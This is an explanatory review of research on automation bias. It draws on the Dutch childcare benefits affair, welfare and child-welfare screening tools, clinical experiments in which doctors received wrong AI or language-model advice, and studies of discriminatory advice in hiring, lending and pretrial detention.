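Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay large sums in childcare benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority's model was one of several causes, though people often cite the affair as a failure of algorithms.

From 2013, a risk model scored benefit applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model was allowed to use a characteristic that the law required officials to disregard. The reviewing officials could see a family's file but were not told why the model had selected it, so they did not know that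 nationality had contributed.

The debts were ruinous because of how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. Parents had to pay a small part of their childcare costs themselves. The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid all of this share had to return the entire benefit for the year. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A parent who was short by a few hundred euros could owe many thousands, whether her case had been flagged by a model, a tip-off or a routine check.

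Managers added to the harm in ways that did not depend on a risk score. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without evidence against each family. The authority also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it labelled as acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

The affair is strong evidence that a missing constraint can do large-scale harm, but poor evidence that it made officials defer to the model. Nobody recorded what they would have decided without the score, and the all-or-nothing rule would have required an official to demand full repayment even from a family she had selected herself. Under a milder rule, the same discriminatory selection would still have been wrong, but many families would have faced some extra paperwork instead of years of debt.

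### Amsterdam's attempt to build the constraint in

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of discrimination with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. A detailed account of the project became public in 2025. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the inputs, but early tests still showed the model wrongly flagging applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Removing an input does not guarantee equal results, because other inputs can be correlated with it. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the gap largely disappeared in tests.

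In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

The developers had made the model treat groups equally on past cases, but this did not guarantee equal treatment for new applicants. They had also focused on some groups, and the errors appeared in others. Because the pilot was short, some of the differences between groups may have been due to chance. Still, the outcome fits the argument of Selbst and colleagues that a fairness formula covers only the comparison written into it. The city found the problem because it measured the model's results on live cases before relying on it.

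The Amsterdam pilot did not test how a built-in constraint affects users. Selbst and colleagues worry that designers will consider a system fair once it contains a mathematical definition of fairness. A caseworker who hears that a model has passed a bias test might make the same assumption and stop looking for unfair results. An imperfect constraint could then make caseworkers more likely to accept the errors that remain.

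### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence on whether staff accept advice that ignores something they know. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The county aims to miss fewer children at risk, carry out fewer needless investigations and make screeners' use of data more consistent (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Screeners always have discretion to weigh the score against everything else.

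De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when a technical fault fed wrong inputs to the tool, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. As a result, some families' scores were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those shown to screeners. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, such as those alleging sexual abuse, because screeners had no choice about them. This left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

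The tool changed which reports screeners chose for investigation. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but its choices matched the recalculated scores more closely afterwards. The investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% for reports that should have carried the tool's "mandatory" label because their predicted risk of placement was very high.

However, screeners did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. The county's later decisions suggest that the screeners were right. After investigation, it opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

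The wrongly high scores are the closest parallel to a commission error. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a report labelled mandatory. They sent an investigator for 66% of all reports with the label and for 57% of those that should not have had it. Because the 66% includes the wrongly labelled reports, the rate for correctly labelled ones must have been higher.

The difference shows that screeners could partly tell wrong labels from right ones, but they followed more than half of the wrong ones. It is unclear how many of those decisions were mistakes. Many of the errors in the scores were small, so a family that narrowly missed the mandatory threshold may well have needed a visit. The recalculated score is also only the model's corrected estimate, and the allegation itself may have justified an investigation. Because the approval rule made it harder to reject a label,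 some screeners may have accepted labels they did not believe.

Reports that should have been mandatory led to an investigation at roughly the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. This could happen if screeners were excellent at correcting errors, or if they ignored the score and read the file. The introduction of the tool made a difference, so they plainly did not ignore the score altogether. But the data cannot show how often a screener noticed a bad score and how often she had decided without it.

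### Resistance depends on what staff can see

Staff are in a similar position when a data fault, rather than an omitted constraint, gives them a score that disagrees with information they have. In Allegheny, that information was easy to reach because screeners heard the allegation and could open the correct records, even while the tool was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. They also point out that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and leave open whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well. Differences between workers matter too. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on the same fault, found that senior screeners persistently sent investigators at higher rates.

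Later interviews support the idea that screeners resist the tool when they can see what it leaves out. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that Allegheny's screeners drew on case details the model lacked and knew that its predictions did not match their own aims. The tool predicts events such as a later removal from home, whereas a screener has to respond to a current allegation. Interviews may overstate resistance, because people are more likely to remember and describe overruling a machine than giving way to it.

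Staff also seem to have partly made up for the omission of equal treatment. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that Allegheny's workers reduced the racial disparities that would have resulted from following the algorithm alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 child-welfare staff, cites the same finding. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening and removals. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* summarises an evaluation which found that the removal gap among investigated reports fell by 73%, from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points. These results are compatible because they use different baselines. Staff with the tool can produce smaller disparities than the tool would alone, and smaller ones than staff did before they had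 it.

The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool under better conditions. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose, for each of 4,681 children, whether the team of about five workers discussing the report would have a score available. The teams knew that the score summarised family history and ignored the new allegation. Before the trial, the teams had practised on examples where following the score would be wrong. A child with no history would have a low score, but state law required an investigation if the report clearly alleged sexual abuse. Another child might have a long history and a high score, but an allegation that did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

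Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it. Having the score did not change the overall rate of investigation or increase investigations of high-scoring children. Even so, hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% compared with the control group. The notes suggest that teams with a score talked more about what the score left out, such as who lived in the household and what had recently changed.

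These teams did not follow the scores closely, as would be expected if an omission made people defer to a model. The score seems to have saved them the work of piecing together the family's history, leaving more attention for the allegation. But the trial compared having a score with having none, and did not vary whether the teams knew what the score left out. Their training, the group discussion and the clear division between the family's history and the current allegation may all have helped. The estimated effect on a broader index of harm was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

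Leaving out such constraints can increase the number of harmful decisions even when it makes people less likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Suppose a tool that takes family circumstances into account gives wrong recommendations in 10 of 100 cases, and staff who would have decided correctly on their own accept five of them. Leaving out family circumstances adds 10 more errors, but the staff know the families and accept only two of these. The share of wrong recommendations they accept falls from 50% (5 of 10) to 35% (7 of 20), but two more families suffer from a wrong decision.

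The result would be worse if staff could not see the missing information, as with the official whose files all come from one district. The child-welfare studies mostly concern facts about a family that a worker can hear on a call or find in a record. They provide less evidence on rules that can be checked only across many cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers protected Hispanic and low-income children from some of the extra investigations that deciding by score alone would have caused, so people may be able to enforce such rules in part. But those workers met in teams every weekday morning to review new reports, which gave them a wider view than an official has when files reach her one at a time.

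Telling users what a model leaves out does not ensure that they allow for it correctly. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which some participants received prompts about relevant information that a model did not have. The prompts changed how people combined that information with the model's output but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. A social worker who knows that the score leaves out the grandmother still has to decide how much difference the grandmother makes.

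## What have experiments with clinicians found?

In Allegheny County, it was often unclear whether a screener who followed a wrong score had made a mistake, because people can disagree about the right decision for a family even afterwards. Clinical experiments mostly avoid this problem by using cases with an agreed answer. Researchers show clinicians advice that is wrong on some of the cases and count the errors. The results vary widely. In one experiment, wrong advice caused errors in 7% of judgements. In another, the least experienced doctors were wrong in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Much of this difference comes from how the experiments were designed.

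### Two pooled figures

Rosbach and colleagues compared their 7% rate of negative consultations with a range of 6% to 11% from four studies published between 1999 and 2006. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), a thesis that contains a longer version of the review by Goddard and colleagues, describes the four studies. Each gave clinicians a text-based tool and compared their answers before and after they used it. Friedman (1999) found that 6% of cases went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, while 12% went from wrong to right. Berner (2003) counted 21 harmful switches in 272 cases, or about 8%. Westbrook (2005) found a rate of 7%, and McKibbon (2006) found 11%.

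These are shares of all cases, and they are low partly because few of the clinicians' initial answers were right. In Westbrook's study, only 29% were right beforehand. If 7% of all cases went from right to wrong, about a quarter of the initially right answers became wrong (7/29). The tool was still useful, since half of the answers were right afterwards, which means about 28% of cases went from wrong to right.

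Not all of these switches were automation bias. McKibbon's physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves, so a harmful switch could come from misreading a good source. Goddard notes that such studies did not control for the effect, and some clinicians may simply have changed their minds.

Goddard pooled four experiments published between 1995 and 2009 and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. The estimate originated there, although Rosbach and colleagues credit it to the 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. In three of the experiments, doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. Clinicians made the wrong decision in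 231 of 427 cases with the computer's output (54%) and in 172 of 407 cases without it (42%). After weighting the studies, Goddard obtained a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

The 26% is therefore a relative increase, not the share of clinicians misled by wrong advice. In absolute terms, clinicians made about 12 extra wrong decisions per 100 cases, on top of the 42 they would have made anyway. A relative increase also depends on how hard the cases are. In the study with the most weight, Hillson (1995), doctors without the computer's report were wrong 70% of the time (40 of 57), so even a report that misled every doctor could have raised their error rate by only 43%.

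The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. In Tsai's ECG study (2003), 30 physicians supplied all 360 readings, but the calculation treats each reading as independent. The thesis also has inconsistent counts of wrong readings for Southern's study (2009), with 56 and 49 in the text but 45 and 25 in the pooled calculation. The discrepancy hardly affects the pooled estimate, because the study has less than a tenth of the weight. A larger limitation is that all four experiments tested older software, so the 26% is not an estimate for current machine-learning tools.

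The ECG studies show that a wrong reading can change treatment. In Southern's experiment, 17 of 56 residents (doctors in specialist training) who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites another study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

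### Experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, reports some of the largest effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

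Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience therefore reduced the drop from about 60 percentage points to 37, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

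The reported gap of 60 percentage points is between accuracy with right suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones, so it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions would have added about 20 points and wrong ones would have taken away 40.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, compared aided with unaided decisions in an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals. They report that wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. If half of the unaided decisions were right, the odds would rise from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, so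 about 91% of decisions would be right.

Training made an even larger difference in a small simulation with 20 radiology residents. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 imaginary breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each report had one version with a reasonable AI estimate of cancer risk and another with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. No resident saw both versions of a case, and half of all the estimates residents saw were wrong.

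The ten residents in their first three years recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25) to 48% (12 of 25). The ten residents in years four and five had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, and their accuracy was nearly the same with reasonable estimates (90.7%) as with wrong ones (89.3%).

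Senior residents resisted wrong advice but Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not, perhaps because their tasks differed. The residents read a written report that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what those findings meant could see that the estimate did not fit. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, so they had less firm evidence for judging the suggestion. Experience may protect clinicians mainly when it gives them a quick way to check the advice.

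Goddard's thesis cites eight earlier papers in which experience affected over-reliance. Inexperienced users are less able to recognise bad advice, and they tended to make more errors because of the system. They also improved the most overall when they used it, because they had more to gain from good advice.

More experienced pathologists also relied less on the program in the study by Rosbach and colleagues. The study's variant of the weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so pathologists with more than 15 years in the field scored an estimated 0.18 lower than those with less than five. However, only two of the 28 participants were in the least experienced group, and the measure does not separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice.

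### Time pressure

Negative consultations were equally common with and without the ten-second countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to cause more. The pathologists relied on the program more when time was short, with an average reliance score of 0.54 compared with 0.48. In the negative consultations, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

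Relying on the program more under time pressure may have been sensible. The countdown increased the pathologists' average error by 1.7 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only 0.5 points when they had the program. Pathologists whose own estimates get worse when they hurry have good reason to give the program's estimate more weight.

Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people and computers, one from 2008 in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and one from 2022 in which it reduced that reliance. They also point out that time pressure in a hospital usually comes from a large number of cases rather than a time limit on each one. A pathologist with 80 slides to finish can choose which to check carefully, but not if every slide has a ten-second limit.

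### Cancers the system does not flag

Most of these experiments study commission errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment on omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong. This fits the idea that an aid can draw attention away from the evidence, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

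In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening staff did not appear to miss more cancers with AI support, as they should have if they generally stopped looking where the AI raised no flag. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include many that readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76).

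MASAI is much stronger evidence about what happens to patients than an experiment with ten readers, but it measures only the net result. The AI could have led radiologists to overlook some cancers while helping them find a larger number of others. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the system would care most about the net result, but studying automation bias requires knowing how often readers missed a cancer they would have found alone.

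Trials of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, also found benefits. In one with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. However, a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that people may come to depend on such prompts. In examinations without the software, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

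### Advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a complete diagnosis with reasons, which takes longer to check than a mark on an image. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions whenever they wanted. The researchers gave one group unaltered suggestions and gave the other group suggestions to which they had added serious errors in three of the six cases. Physicians in the second group reasoned less accurately, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

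A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, and most experiments provide no way to tell. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that handles this problem well. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on difficult cases. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o models followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but doctors saw its suggestions in only 140 consultations, chosen at random.

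The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where its advice was hidden, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of these (40%). Most of the agreement in the first group would therefore probably have occurred without the advice. A study without this comparison would have counted all of it as over-reliance. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

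The assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions had brought out, which may partly explain why doctors so often agreed with advice they could not see. If a doctor asked mostly about the wrong illness, the assistant received mostly evidence about that illness. Amin and colleagues modelled this overlap in evidence. A doctor who sees the assistant's suggestion may mistake it for independent confirmation.

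The hidden suggestions can also be used to estimate how well the doctors told good advice from bad. If the assistant was right in all the other consultations, doctors matched it in 73 of 89 cases when they could see its suggestion (82%) and in 47 of 73 when they could not (64%). Showing the advice therefore raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. But right advice had less room to raise agreement. Seeing it persuaded about half of the doctors who would otherwise have disagreed (18 points out of a possible 36), whereas seeing wrong advice persuaded 28% of them (17 out of 60). The doctors seem to have been somewhat selective, although these numbers are too small to be sure.

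Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The study design favoured the assistant, because doctors without it could not consult any reference works. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, as an author affiliation.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found a larger improvement. Fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions, then answered each again after seeing GPT-4's advice or asking it for advice. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. No group reconsidered its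 answers without GPT-4, so reconsidering alone may account for part of the gain.

In the same trial, GPT-4's advice could easily have been harmful instead of helpful. On the first question, only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer, to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. The researchers then showed all the physicians an answer they had obtained from GPT-4 in advance, which recommended the emergency department. When the researchers repeated the prompt in 2024, the model sometimes recommended the stress test instead. That answer would have confirmed the wrong choice most of the physicians had made.

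### Good advice that clinicians do not use

Clinicians also reject advice that would have helped them. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience misread about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test cases, so accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 70%. The reported rates imply that very experienced radiologists were right on about 71% of the 40 cases and inexperienced ones on about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, and they rejected enough right suggestions that they would have done better to accept everything.

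*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier trial by Goh's group in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases with ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This gap looks like under-reliance, but the trial did not record why physicians failed to benefit. Some may have dismissed correct suggestions, while others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer.

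*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps more with images because clinicians can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at the spot that the software has marked, but a physician who wants to check a suggested diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning herself. The same difficulty might make people accept bad advice. A user who can't easily tell whether advice is right may follow wrong suggestions in some cases and reject right ones in others. None of these trials varied how hard the advice was to check, so the explanation remains untested. It also has to account for another trial, cited by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about treatment.

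### Why the rates differ

| Experiment | How often the advice was wrong | What the rate counts | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs and infusion orders, pooled by Goddard | Always, in the cases counted | Wrong decisions after wrong advice | 54% | 42% without advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 30% of test cases | Wrong ratings after wrong advice | 80% | 20% after right advice |
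| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 30% of test cases | Wrong ratings after wrong advice | 55% | 18% after right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior residents | 50% | Wrong recommendations after wrong advice | 55% | 23% after right advice |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, senior residents | 50% | Wrong recommendations after wrong advice | 11% | 9% after right advice |
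| Cusacovich and colleagues | 36% of consultations with visible advice | First diagnoses that matched wrong advice | 57% | 40% with the advice hidden |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Varied with the program's own errors | Right judgements spoiled, among all assessments | 7% | None |

The 7% in the last row looks far better than the 80% in the second mostly because the denominators differ. The 80% also includes radiologists who would have been wrong without any suggestion.

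The share of planted errors also affects any error rate calculated over the whole workload. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were wrong in 80% of cases with wrong suggestions, which made up 30% of the test, so errors after wrong advice occurred in 24% of all test cases. If they had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong only 2% of the time, the figure would have been 1.6%. But users have less reason to check a system that seldom fails, so an experiment with many planted errors may understate how readily they would follow a wrong suggestion from such a system.

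*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the 30% error rate as far higher than in systems in clinical use. This may be true of good screening software, but the same review describes a worse system, a sepsis-prediction model installed in hundreds of US hospitals. An independent test later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that 88% of its alerts were false.

Simulated tests differ from practice in other ways. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment knew that their ratings would not affect a patient, so they had less reason to check the advice carefully. Researchers also choose cases hard enough to produce disagreement. With easier cases, clinicians would more often have a firm answer of their own, and wrong advice would probably mislead fewer of them.

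### Which causes can these experiments test?

Dratsch, Qazi and Dusunceli Atman and their colleagues all wrote or selected the wrong advice themselves, so it didn't come from a mismatched objective or a missing constraint. Clinicians still made more mistakes when they saw it. Automation bias can therefore occur without either cause. Either might make the bias worse, but an experiment with planted errors can't show this unless it compares different kinds of error.

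The pathology experiment and the Madrid study used working models that made their own mistakes, so the errors clinicians encountered were more realistic. But all participants in each study used the same system, so neither study could compare the effects of different objectives.

The kind of error that software makes may affect whether people accept it. In a 2001 study by Moberg, discussed in Goddard's thesis, people using detection software showed no automation bias. Moberg's main explanation was that the software's false alarms were generally unlike people's mistakes, so observers could easily dismiss them. Software with more human-like errors might have misled them more often. If so, a model's objective could affect how often people accept its errors, because it influences which errors the model makes.

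The third cause, misjudgement of the system, is easier to test because researchers can change what clinicians believe about a system while keeping its advice the same. Dratsch and colleagues tried to make their system seem more reliable than it was by starting with ten correct suggestions. But all the radiologists saw these suggestions, so the results do not show whether the false impression made any difference. A second group that saw some errors in the first ten cases would have allowed a comparison.

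Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. Median confidence in wrong estimates was 3 among junior residents and 1 among senior ones. The junior residents may have overrated the system, or they may have known too little about breast imaging to recognize a wrong estimate. In the second case, telling them how often the system errs would help less than teaching them more radiology.

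Another experiment suggests that clinicians can follow bad advice without exaggerated faith in machines. The researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, and diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The physicians may have trusted both advisers too much, or been unsure of their own answers and willing to defer to anyone who seemed competent.

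## What has been found in courts, public agencies and armed forces?

In a study of public services, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and a further experiment gave the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias.

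The finding is narrow because the comparison tests only whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. If people followed wrong advice from both equally often, they would be over-relying on both, but the comparison would show no difference.

The further experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of who made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. It could produce unequal treatment even if an algorithm made the same mistakes about every group. For example, if an algorithm wrongly predicts failure for 20 minority teachers and 20 others, and officials accept 12 of the predictions about minority teachers but 6 of those about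 the others, minority teachers receive twice as many wrong decisions.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues looked for similar effects among people who make such decisions for a living in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a proxy for performance at work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

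The researchers then trained machine-learning models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

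This comes close to testing whether a missing constraint causes automation bias. The generic models had no rule against using gender and nationality, the fair models were constrained by one, and similar people received advice from each. Leaving out the rule made the advice discriminatory, but the professionals were no more likely to follow one system than the other.

The test has weaknesses. The professionals knew which kind of system they were using, whereas users of a real system may not know that it lacks a constraint. They also followed both systems so little that a difference would have been hard to detect. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

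Such weak influence was still enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians. If advice always favours the man and raises his chance of being chosen by only five percentage points, men will get about 50 extra places in 1,000 choices between a man and a woman. Yet someone watching a single manager would probably think she was ignoring the software.

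Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. Professionals with AI support earned no more than those without it. But the two descriptions can both apply, because the professionals made too little use of the systems' information about performance, and those with the generic system still took on some of its discrimination.

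The study also concludes that professionals overrode the fair system in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic one more often when it matched their preferences. This pattern does not establish selective adherence, because it would also appear if advice influenced professionals equally whichever applicant it recommended. Suppose a manager who decides alone picks the German applicant in 60% of pairs with one German and one Italian, and a recommendation makes her five percentage points more likely to choose the applicant it recommends. She will agree with the system 65% of the time when it recommends the German and 45% of the time when it recommends the Italian.

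We can tell the difference by comparing her choices with those of people who had no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues did this and found that personal preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system. The professionals acted on their prejudices, but the AI did not strengthen this effect. This counts against selective adherence in hiring and lending, at least in an experiment where the participants had just written down their own preferences.

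Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. They also complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they could not judge either the AI or themselves.

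These interviews point to the influence of an employer, which the experiment left out. Its participants had no boss and earned about four to six euros. A loan officer whose bank has chosen a scoring system may feel that rejecting its advice is disloyal, so she could follow discriminatory advice more often than the participants did. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion, since the professionals who received a warning still discriminated against women.

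### Why judges are harder to study than radiologists

Some courts use a score to help decide whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial. The score estimates the risk that the defendant, if released, will fail to appear in court or commit another crime. When a judge detains a defendant, neither the judge nor researchers can find out whether he would have returned to court, whereas researchers running a clinical experiment choose mammograms for which they already know the answer.

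Suppose a tool assesses 100 defendants and recommends releasing 80 and detaining 20. The judge agrees in most cases but detains 10 of the 80 and releases 8 of the 20.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Can anyone check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 70 | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 10 | No |
| Detain | Release | 8 | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 12 | No |

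If the tool wrongly recommended detaining someone and the judge accepted the advice, a commission error, that person is among the 12 defendants in the last row. Researchers can't identify the error, because a person in jail can't miss a court date. When the judge overrode the tool, they can see whether the eight people she released against its advice came to court, but not whether the ten she detained against it would have.

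Even visible overrides are hard to score. Suppose a judge releases eight defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and two fail to appear. Six of the eight overrides then look right. But if the tool had put each defendant's risk at 40%, about three failures would be expected, so two are weak evidence against its estimates. Whether a 40% risk justifies jail also depends on how much value is placed on a person's liberty. Unlike the percentage of tumour cells on a pathologist's slide, the right recommendation for a defendant therefore can't be determined without such value judgements.

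Researchers can test whether the score changes judges' decisions by showing it to them in a random selection of cases. Observational records can't establish this. The experiment by itself doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, because if judges detain more defendants, researchers can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. To judge accuracy, researchers have to add assumptions or find a comparison, such as similar defendants who happened to come before stricter or more lenient judges.

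De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that automation bias may be weaker in court because judges work in public and, in some places, face election. They cite research in which social accountability reduced the bias. The evidence on accountability is mixed, though. Imposing it made no significant difference among the pilots Mosier studied, and many Canadian judges and lawyers saw risk tools as a protection for themselves.

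Accountability could both increase and reduce judges' reliance on risk scores if they respond mainly to the mistakes that come to light. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high score may see her name in the newspapers if he commits a violent crime, but she hears nothing more if she detains a harmless defendant because of the same score. Accountability would then make her more likely to accept high scores and more willing to overrule low ones. A study that averaged these two effects could find no overall effect.

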